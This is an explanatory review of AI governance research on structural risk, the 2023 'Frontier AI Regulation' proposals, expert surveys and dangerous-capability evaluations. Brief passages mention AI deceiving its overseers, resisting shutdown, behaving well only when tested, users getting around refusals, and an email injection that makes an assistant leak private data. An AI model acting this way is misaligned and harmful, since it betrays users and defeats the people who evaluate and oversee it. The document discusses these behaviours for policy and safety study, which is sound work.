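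The article's claim about the braking was stronger than the early evidence supported. MIT Technology Review reported a preliminary finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the emergency brakes would have reacted about 1.3 seconds before impact, but the NTSB had not yet addressed whether that was soon enough. Later evidence was more favourable to the claim. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reports that Volvo, which made the car, found that the car would have avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations.

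Uber's motive for disabling the brakes is less certain. Uber told reporters that Volvo's built-in braking was incompatible with its own system (Streetsblog, 2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. It also describes an ordinary technical failure in which Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, each time treating her as a new object and losing track of her path. Engineers may well have had both technical and competitive reasons for disabling the brakes, but the competitive reasons cannot be the full explanation.

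The result of the test depends on who counts as the agent. A different engineer would have faced the same pressure and might have made the same choice, but a more cautious company would probably have kept a working backup. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB (2019) said that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing its function. The crash therefore looks structural if the agent is the engineer, and much less so if it is the company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not say which level to use. The choice matters a great deal for policy because a rule that binds a company can change the incentives of everyone inside it.

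The official findings partly support their complaint about focusing on the last causal step. The trade publication FenderBender (2019) reported that the NTSB named the car's human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the main cause. But in a letter to the federal road safety regulator, the NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and the need for risk-management requirements when companies test automated vehicles on public roads. Elsewhere, it faulted Arizona's oversight. Good accident investigators already examine the whole causal chain, so the first step of the 2019 argument describes poor accident analysis better than the field's best work.

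### Dafoe's wider versions

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe connected the idea to three pictures of what advanced AI might be like. In the *superintelligence* perspective, one or a few AI agents far surpass human abilities. In the *ecology* perspective, many different AI systems coexist, some resembling agents and others services or corporations. In the *general-purpose technology* perspective, AI is comparable to steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems can transform economies and armies.

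Dafoe thought that these pictures were compatible, but that people who hold the first tend to think about accidents and misuse. That picture directs attention to a particular developer who could avert disaster just before deployment. The other two make structural risk easier to see. His example of structural risk was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, although it is hard to blame any one person or group for them.

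Dafoe concluded that the more someone expects superintelligence to emerge suddenly and soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. Giving more weight to the other two pictures increases the need to understand existing institutions and draw on social science. By this reasoning, a researcher could turn from structural questions to frontier developers because their forecast about AI had changed, without deciding that structure was unimportant. Dafoe himself favoured a broad portfolio. He argued that indirect causes can deserve as much attention as direct ones, just as policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

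Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter broadened the theory again by treating the race that sacrifices safety as one instance of value erosion, the fourth danger in the agenda. He wrote that global economic competition may already be eroding values such as sustainability, privacy, equality and decentralised technological development. He also widened the agenda's category of totalitarianism to include inequality and social turbulence.

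In the chapter, Dafoe treated even the alignment of AI systems, usually a technical subject, as partly political. Societies have always struggled to control powerful bodies such as armies, corporations and political parties, and their solutions periodically fail. He expected this problem to become entangled with the control of AI as AI gives certain groups more power. Dafoe, GovAI's founder, was still arguing a year before *Frontier AI Regulation* that the field should be broad and welcome people with different motives, because solving any one problem might require insight from another discipline.

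### Two ideas under one name

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone accepted the core of the 2019 article but had noticed people using "structural risk" to mean different things. Sam Clarke was a researcher at GovAI, and the post drew heavily on Zwetsloot's own explanations.

They separated "AI risks with structural causes" from "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", which correspond to the two directions in the 2019 article. The Uber crash had structural causes, but an AI system was driving the car. When AI makes nuclear forces vulnerable, the weapons that do the damage may contain no AI. The difference matters for remedies because thorough testing of an AI system may catch a fault caused by competitive pressure, but testing a submarine-tracking system won't reveal how a frightened government would react to it.

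Clarke and Whittlestone also argued that structure is mainly a perspective for examining any risk, and only secondarily a category. If so, it makes sense to ask how much a given risk would fall if the actors' incentives changed, and to compare that with other interventions, but not to ask what share of existential risk is structural or how much effort structural risks deserve as a group. This seems the most useful form of the idea, because it shifts the debate from how to classify risks to how to reduce them.

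Clarke, who had tried to make the categories precise, later became more sceptical of them. Replying to a reader who objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, Clarke wrote that the scheme "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Clarke argued that things go wrong because of ill intent, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" due to incentives. This is a substantial concession, but it leaves the 2019 argument largely intact because Clarke still wanted people to look for bad incentives among the causes.

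### Accident, negligence and blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger criticized the older terms. He thought "accident" suggests something unforeseeable and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He expected something in between, in which developers deploy AI recklessly because they will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

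A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists three legal terms for this middle ground, where harm is neither purely accidental nor the person's aim. *Oblique intent* means that someone knows the harm will be a side effect, *recklessness* means that they know it might be, and *negligence* means that they should have known.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that Krueger had the connotations backwards. People speak of the Boeing 737 MAX "accidents" and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular is at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. He worried that the word "accident" would lead people to conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

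Both were right, because whether pressure explains an action is a separate question from whether someone deserves blame for it. Uber's engineers could have been under real pressure and also have acted badly. The one-agent test concerns only how far a change in someone's behaviour would lower the risk, so it cannot be used to excuse anyone.

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes defended the word "accident" as a term for outcomes that an AI system's designers never intended, but he also gave an example that makes a strong case for a third category. In his example, two countries at war each use AI to help them win, and the fighting wipes out humanity. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because the systems did what their operators wanted, and he would not necessarily call it misuse by either side. He agreed with Krueger that the two terms do not divide up the existential risks well.

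### Does every risk qualify?

Krueger thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like the risk from climate change. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, also held that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and cited Clarke for the view that most are inherently structural. Kilian misreads Clarke and Whittlestone, who had warned against treating structure as having a measurable share of the total risk.

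If nearly every risk counts as structural, the label cannot help anyone decide what to do. Commercial pressure might explain why a company sold a model that helps a poisoner, but refusing that one customer would still prevent the poisoning. If two armies are automating in response to each other, one programmer's refusal to take part would not have a comparable effect. Both cases have structural causes, but they differ in degree, according to how much more a change in incentives would achieve than a change in one person's decision.

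### Later attempts at classification

Some writers simply adopted the three categories. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as the risks organisations have to manage, and refers readers to the 2019 article for structural risks. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) applies the structural perspective to one problem, the use of AI for reasoning under uncertainty, and stresses that risks may depend on one another as well as on shared causes.

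Kilian made a more ambitious attempt, with three classes:

- **Antecedent structural causes** exist before the AI system does its damage. An example is the norm of openness among software developers, which can spread unsafe models.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology. Kilian's main example is social media algorithms that gradually change what people believe and want.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** occur when the two reinforce each other. China removes barriers between civilian and military research, the United States restricts chip exports, and China speeds up its own chip production.

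Kilian named three drivers behind these classes (trust, power and incentives) and traced each from the individual to the global level. The feedback loops are new, because Clarke and Whittlestone had treated the two directions separately. But the scheme is a weak way to sort risks. Kilian wrote that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which leaves nothing to separate the third class from the others. Kilian also gave using AI to design a bioweapon as an example of the second class, although most people would call that misuse.

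*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, turned the one-agent test into a formal definition. It lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

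Later in the same document, Shah and colleagues described structural risks differently, as harms that nobody intends and whose causes develop slowly enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. This doesn't match the earlier definition, because a war that escalated within minutes between automated forces could meet the definition but would develop too quickly to fit the description. Sudden escalation was among Dafoe's original fears, but Shah and colleagues' examples are mostly gradual, such as people losing their sense of achievement or handing more and more political and economic decisions to AI.

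They defined structural risks but left them outside the paper's scope, because each such risk often needs its own solution and many require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. That is a reasonable division of labour for a technical plan. They also wrote that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, while assessing structural risks requires looking at the wider setting in which people use it.

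Other recent schemes divide AI risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a class of "systemic risks", which includes mass unemployment and concentrated power, and covers race dynamics and collective-action problems in a separate part. Clarke and Whittlestone make a similar distinction between AI's effects on society and the effects of social pressures on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines the last as arising from widespread deployment across society and the economy. That definition covers AI's effect on structure, but the report has no separate category for competitive pressure on developers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether the model succeeded at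 something dangerous or failed at something useful, so a risk with mixed causes doesn't have to fit into a single category.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) applies the structural argument within a single company. It argues that an AI developer can complete every safety process, including red-teaming and model evaluations, and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice. If so, it is too simple to treat the company as a single agent that could just choose to be careful, and the boardroom view of the Uber crash would need some revision. The historical evidence comes from three technological disasters, so it cannot show how often organisations with the same internal pressures avoid disaster.

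## What did the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation propose?

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) turned from the pressures on AI developers to what governments should require of them. They argued that governments should help develop safety standards for the most capable models, find out what developers are doing, and make sure developers follow the standards. They were much less definite about enforcement, and discussed licences at some length without recommending that any government introduce them straight away.

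### Who wrote it

Four of the paper's 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation, and eight gave an AI company or its research arm (four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI). Most of the other twelve worked at universities, think tanks or a law firm.

GovAI said that several of its researchers took part, which if anything understates Anderljung's role. The contribution notes credit three people with setting the paper's direction as well as with writing and research: Anderljung, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. GovAI's summer 2023 *Webinar* on the paper names Anderljung and O'Keefe as the lead authors. O'Keefe was also the first author of *The Windfall Clause*. Dafoe is not an author, but the authors thanked him for feedback.

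"Frontier AI Regulation" states that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim and does not commit the author's employer. In GovAI's summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect co-authors who worked at companies of tilting the paper towards their employers' interests, and called this suspicion "healthy". The paper is therefore better evidence of what Anderljung and a few colleagues were working on than of an official GovAI position.

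### What counts as a frontier model

A model counts as frontier AI if it *could* severely threaten public safety, even if nobody has yet found a dangerous capability in it, because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone had tested it. The authors gave four examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough:

- helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
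- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

"Frontier AI Regulation" said that no model then in use posed severe risks in this sense, but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation could.

The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. One example is a drug-discovery system that, in an experiment the paper cites, searched for toxic molecules and found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The authors reasoned that people who build a dangerous narrow tool usually intend the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws can deal with them.

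The paper quotes an earlier definition of frontier AI by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, so it is more accurate to credit it with its own definition than with introducing the term "frontier" AI models, although some of the co-authors later wrote in Lawfare that it had introduced the term.

### From a definition to a legal test

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too vague for a statute. A developer needs to know before training whether the rules will apply, but nobody can reliably tell at that stage what a model will be able to do. An appendix discusses several possible tests without settling on one.

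The simplest option is a compute threshold, under which the law could cover any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" estimated that this much compute would cost roughly $100 million or more. A threshold is objective, developers can check their plans against it, and anyone who can afford to cross it can probably afford to comply. The paper also suggested exempting every model below the threshold, so that small companies and academics would know the rules did not apply to them.

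Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and escape the rules. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested that the threshold could fall according to a formula as newer models scored better on standard tests.

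Open release creates another gap in the compute threshold, because one developer could publish a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and someone else could exceed the threshold by training it with 2 × 10^25 more. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

Another option was to regulate only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. That would narrow the rules as regulators learned more, but a regulator would have to judge whether a new algorithm or dataset made a planned model more capable. Some authors preferred to drop danger from the definition and cover any development that pushes the frontier of broad AI capabilities. The disagreement was substantial because their definition could cover models that nobody had reason to think dangerous.

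### Three reasons why these models are hard to regulate

Many AI rules apply to particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that these rules would leave some severe risks from frontier models unaddressed, and gave three reasons.

*Frontier AI Regulation* calls the first reason the "unexpected capabilities problem". As developers add compute and data, a model's overall error rate on its training task tends to fall smoothly, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Its examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do, and its abilities can grow after release if users train it further on specialised data, connect it to tools or tell it to reason step by step.

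The *deployment safety problem* is that developers cannot reliably control how a model behaves once people are using it. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data. Part of the problem would remain even if a model obeyed its developer perfectly, because the same persuasive writing may be advertising or propaganda, depending on who asks for it.

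The *proliferation problem* is that capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Others can get hold of its capabilities if the developer releases it openly, if a rival reproduces it, or if someone steals it. The authors gave several examples:

| Original | What happened next | Time |
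|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA | Users posted the restricted model online | About 1 week |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
| DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 | Researchers released the similarly capable OpenFold | About 2 years |

*Frontier AI Regulation* warns that these cases are not necessarily typical. Another of its examples, a Stanford attempt to recreate ChatGPT for under $600, is weak evidence because, according to a footnote, the method does not seem to match the larger model's capabilities. But copying has remained fairly quick. The think tank IAPS cites an estimate in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones.

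The three problems make each other worse. If a company releases a model without knowing about a dangerous capability, it cannot design safeguards against that capability, and copies of the model may have spread by the time anyone finds out.

### Do dangerous capabilities appear without warning?

The claim about sudden improvements was already in dispute when the paper came out. It goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), they plotted accuracy against scale on several benchmarks and reported abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models. But *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that many abilities improve smoothly and that some never rise above chance in any model.

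Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps might be a "mirage" created by the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a test that counts only exact answers can show a jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Suppose a task has 20 equally hard steps, and a model must get all of them right. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 70% to 80%, its share of perfect answers rises only from about 0.1% to 1%. If the chance per step rises from 90% to 99%, the share of perfect answers rises from 12% to 82%. Someone who counted only perfect answers would see almost no progress before a sudden jump, which they could have anticipated by scoring the individual steps.

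Anderljung and colleagues discussed this argument in another appendix and did not think it fully disproved the claim. They replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They added that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict the result. For example, it is unclear whether a wrong answer in mathematics should be scored by how close the number is or by how many steps went wrong.

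The second reply is stronger. A smooth measure found after an ability has appeared explains the jump, but a regulator needs the measure beforehand. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in very small models, which is some evidence that not every jump depends on large scale. The regulatory argument doesn't require a true jump, because an ability that improves steadily can still surprise a company that never tested for it.

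A better test came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance was clearest in exploiting known software weaknesses. It was less clear in finding new ones, because earlier models were already good at this and companies were suddenly spending much more on looking for them.

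Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a jump in cyber capabilities, which were already improving quickly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

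This supports a moderate version of the 2023 premise. Forecasters could see that models were getting better at cyberattacks but were wrong about how soon the models would reach a given level. Seven months is a long time for a software company that needs to fix its products, but it is much less than a reader might expect if they took the premise to mean that abilities appear without warning. The model's size was also a warning sign. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not surprised that the model was above trend on a general index of capabilities, because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier models.

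It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have expected the cyber skills in particular. The company said, in a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), that it had not explicitly trained the model in them and that they were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that they came from deliberate training by trial and error. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right without access to the training records.

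Testing did catch the danger before a general release. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called the model's skill a "step-change" and gave it as one of the main reasons Anthropic first offered the model only to selected partners. But a company that tested only an early version would have underestimated what it was about to release. Epoch AI found that a version from partway through development was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received was much stronger.

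### Standards, visibility and compliance

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* proposed three "building blocks" for regulation. The first is a process for writing safety standards. Companies would try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups, and the best practices would become national and international standards and perhaps eventually law. Governments could speed this up by funding research on tests, giving academics computing resources, and requiring proof of safety when they buy AI systems for high-stakes uses.

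The second block is meant to let regulators know what developers are doing. Companies could disclose information voluntarily, or the law could require them to report it. Regulators could also have companies audited and protect employees who reveal safety problems. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that a regulator holding secrets about frontier models would be a target, so it should collect only the information it needs and share it with few people.

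The third block is compliance. The mildest option is self-regulation, in which companies voluntarily seek certification that they meet the standards. "Frontier AI Regulation" describes this as useful preparation for formal rules but probably insufficient on its own. A stronger option is a supervisory authority that can investigate companies, publicise breaches, impose fines and, in the worst cases, keep a company out of the market. The strongest option is licensing.

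### How far the authors supported licensing

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argues that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. It says that licensing the models of 2023 could impose an excessive burden.

They discussed two kinds of licence. For a *deployment licence*, the developer would have to show that its model met the safety standards before releasing it widely. A *development licence* would apply earlier, and might require good security and a risk assessment before training began. The authors gave three reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough:

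- Thieves can steal a model before its release.
- Companies often use a new model internally and test it on a small scale first, so the boundary between development and deployment is blurred.
- A company might never release a powerful model, and instead use it privately to develop other products.

Development licences are less common in other industries, but "Frontier AI Regulation" cites American precedents in the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. These precedents show that governments sometimes regulate research. They are less helpful with the difficult part of licensing AI development, which is judging whether a model will be dangerous before it exists.

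The authors' support for their proposals varied a lot:

| Proposal | Position in the paper |
|---|---|
| Develop safety standards | Supported, with work to start immediately |
| Give regulators more information | Supported, with existing efforts to expand |
| Involve government in ensuring compliance | Necessary for frontier models |
| Adopt the initial safety standards | Suggested as a minimum, with details to follow |
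| Create an authority that can impose penalties | One option |
| Require a deployment licence | An option for the highest risks |
| Require a development licence | A possible addition to a deployment licence |
| Set a threshold of 10^26 operations | An example, with no definite recommendation |

In GovAI's similarly cautious summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager wrote that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements", and listed whether licensing was warranted and feasible "right now" among their open questions. It is fair to say that the paper made a case for preparing for licensing, but it did not call for immediate licensing.

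The final version of *Frontier AI Regulation* kept this position on licensing and the same headline proposals, despite four months of public debate that included the first global AI Safety Summit. The version that OpenAI posted on 6 July 2023 has the same 24 authors as the final version of 7 November, and the abstracts are identical apart from punctuation. Both list licensing among the options they "consider".

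### The safety standards in practice

Anderljung and colleagues suggested four minimum standards, which they thought would suit many existing foundation models too:

1. Assess the risks thoroughly, with tests for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control the model.
2. Bring in outside experts to examine the model.
3. Follow agreed rules about how to release a model, given its assessed risk.
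4. Keep watching for new information after release, and respond to it.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also said that frontier models would probably need stricter standards. Developers might have to avoid large jumps in capability, predict a model's abilities before training it, use the best available alignment and security methods, and set up internal bodies to check how they handle risk.

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose assistant with four times the compute of the largest model known to be safe. If the standard allowed only a doubling, the company would first have to build and test a smaller model. Before the full training run, it would do small experiments to predict what the assistant could do, and would protect its systems against theft. Training can take months, so it might also test copies saved partway through.

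When training ends, the company's testers find that the assistant can help design vaccines, but can also predict which changes to a pathogen would let it escape vaccine immunity. The company checks whether people could easily get the same help elsewhere, because the authors counted a capability as dangerous only if it significantly added to the existing risk. It also checks whether users can trick the assistant into answering harmful requests, and whether the assistant can deceive its evaluators. Outside experts run their own tests, with enough time and access to do so properly.

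The result determines how the company may release the assistant:

| Assessed risk | Example in the paper | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature well but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help with vaccines and with pathogens that evade them | Release with strong safeguards |
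| Severe risks that safeguards cannot control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

This assistant has safe uses, so the company releases it but verifies customers' identities, limits further training by users and bans some applications. Every three months, the company repeats a lighter version of the risk assessment. Six months after release, users connect the assistant to software that orders laboratory services, and it becomes able to design a dangerous pathogen and have it made. The assistant now belongs in the bottom row of the table, so the company withdraws it. The company can do this only because it kept the model on its own servers. If it had published the model, copies would still be in use.

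Under a licensing regime, the regulator would also have to approve a model's release, and perhaps its training. With or without licences, the proposals depend heavily on the quality of the tests. The authors said existing methods were at an early stage, and warned that shallow audits could give false assurance.

### Harms set aside and drawbacks admitted

"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that regulating frontier models should be only one part of AI policy, and that the harms of existing systems needed urgent attention. It gave only a few examples of how society could defend itself against dangerous capabilities, such as having companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.

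"Frontier AI Regulation" attributes the harms it covers to "intentional misuse or accident" and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay in support. This is an odd use of the essay, since its main purpose was to argue that those two categories were not enough. One passage on risk assessment is closer to the structural view, since it would require regulation to continuously map how capabilities interact with "wider systems of institutions and incentives". But the proposed standards contain no procedure for doing this.

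"Frontier AI Regulation" also listed international cooperation, which had been central to the 2018 agenda, among the practical details still to work out. It suggested that the United States or Britain could regulate first and build an international regime with allies later. Leading countries might then subsidise other countries' access to AI in return for help in controlling its spread, as some have done with nuclear technology.

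"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that regulation carries its own risks. Compliance costs could slow useful innovation, including safety research. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and governments could abuse their power over AI development. Regulators would need expertise that mostly exists inside the companies, which might then shape the rules in their own favour. That last concern is hard to dismiss because a third of the paper's authors had ties to AI companies. The proposed safeguards included stronger competition policy, advice from academics and civil society, and a waiting period before people could move between a regulator and the companies it oversees.

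Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that governments could reduce this risk by regulating any model available in their country, wherever its developer is based, because companies would not want to lose those customers.

Finally, the approach assumes that frontier models will stay expensive to build, so that a regulator has only a few companies to watch. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that if millions of people could build such models, governments might need to put more effort into regulating how people use them and protecting society against dangerous uses.

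## What evidence and tools stood behind the proposals?

*Frontier AI Regulation* assumed that experts would roughly agree on what developers should do, that tests would reveal dangerous capabilities in time, and that a regulator could find out who was training the largest models. It left the support for these assumptions to other work, and GovAI researchers and their collaborators published on all three between early 2023 and early 2024. The same authors recur across these papers, so the papers are less independent of one another than their number might suggest.

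### What experts thought developers should do

In spring 2023, seven GovAI researchers surveyed experts about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers asked how far respondents agreed with 50 statements, which they took from the labs' existing practices and plans, published proposals and discussions with colleagues (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*).

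The researchers chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and then added some individuals from elsewhere. They invited 92 people and 51 replied: 25 from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. Respondents had to rate 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. The scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement.

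Support was very high. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven measures had 98% agreement, which means all but one of the 51 respondents:

- risk assessment before release
- tests for dangerous capabilities
- audits of models by third parties
- safety restrictions on how people use a model
- external red teams, who attack a system to find its faults
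- monitoring of models and their uses after release
- internal review of research before publication

The average scores show where enthusiasm fell away:

| Highest averages | Score | Lowest averages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 | Notify a state body before release | 0.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
| Commission third-party audits | 1.8 | Let other labs' researchers examine a model | 0.7 |
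| Restrict unsafe uses | 1.8 | Avoid large jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Commission red teams | 1.8 | Notify other labs before release | 0.4 |

Some of the least popular measures are important to the regulatory scheme. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that frontier developers might need to avoid large jumps in capability, and 16% of respondents disagreed, more than for any other statement. A regulator that wants to know what developers are doing would also want notice before a release. Lab staff rated that idea 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 among academics, although the difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Notifying other labs was the only measure without majority support. About 42% agreed with it, and most of the rest were neutral or unsure.

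Nearly half of the respondents worked at labs, but this barely affected the overall result. Lab staff averaged 1.54, civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16, so counting the three groups equally would lower the overall average only from 1.39 to about 1.35. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed with the most popular measures, 54% of the 92 people invited would still have been in favour.

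The larger problem is how the 92 experts were chosen. Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged a likely bias towards experts they already knew. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named include Dafoe, Trager and two people from Open Philanthropy, which GovAI has described as its largest funder. Seven of the 33 also co-wrote the main paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, which came out the same month.

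The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, later organised two outside reviews of the survey. According to the *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, both reviewers rated the work highly but saw limitations, including sampling bias and the gap between agreeing in the abstract and acting in practice. The evaluation also includes the objection that labs may naturally agree with statements drawn from their own practices.

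Schuett and colleagues anticipated the first problem, arguing that the field was small and that their sample of 92 included a large share of its leading experts. They called the high level of agreement on abstract statements "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of measures that already had broad support. The survey is good evidence that people in and around the labs accepted the outline of the safety standards, but weak evidence that the measures work or that safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power would have chosen the same ones. None of the 50 statements concerned licences, so the survey does not support licensing, the most contested part of the scheme.

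### Testing for danger

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, made the fullest case for dangerous-capability evaluations. Its 21 authors included Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind. The paper addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and comparable disruption to society.

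Shevlane and colleagues proposed two sorts of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations would cover nine capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, political strategy, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. Alignment evaluations would test what a model is inclined to do, such as resist being shut down or pursue goals that its developer did not give it. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

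The results would inform decisions before, during and after training, much as in the standards Anderljung and colleagues proposed two months later. If forecasts from earlier models or tests during training were worrying enough, the developer would pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. After release, the developer would expand access gradually and retest the model whenever it was significantly updated.

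In a mature system, an auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run. Licensing would depend on something like this process, since a regulator needs evidence about the model to decide sensibly.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that evaluations can miss abilities nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance significantly. A model might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and developers might train models to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended keeping some tests private, studying a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and treating evaluation as necessary but insufficient.

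They also left structural risks out of scope, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay, because such risks depend heavily on factors outside the model. Structural thinking still shaped one of their warnings, for which they cited the race model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. If a developer shares its test results, rivals may learn that they have fallen behind and cut safety work to catch up. They suggested that developers could share alignment problems promptly but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold.

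### How reliable the tests have proved

Since 2023, evaluations have been better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. In the clearest success, Anthropic's tests detected the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview before a general release. Shevlane and colleagues had described close to this sequence.

The same case shows how a test can mislead, since a reassuring result from the weaker mid-development version would soon have been out of date. Forecasting from earlier models has also been less reliable than testing the finished product, and Britain's AI Security Institute twice underestimated how quickly AI cyber capabilities would improve.

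A harder problem for alignment evaluations is that models may recognise when they are being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this has become more common, and dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In 2023 the problem was mostly theoretical. It weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that behaves well may only have recognised the test. If a model writes a working exploit during a test, the result still shows that it can.

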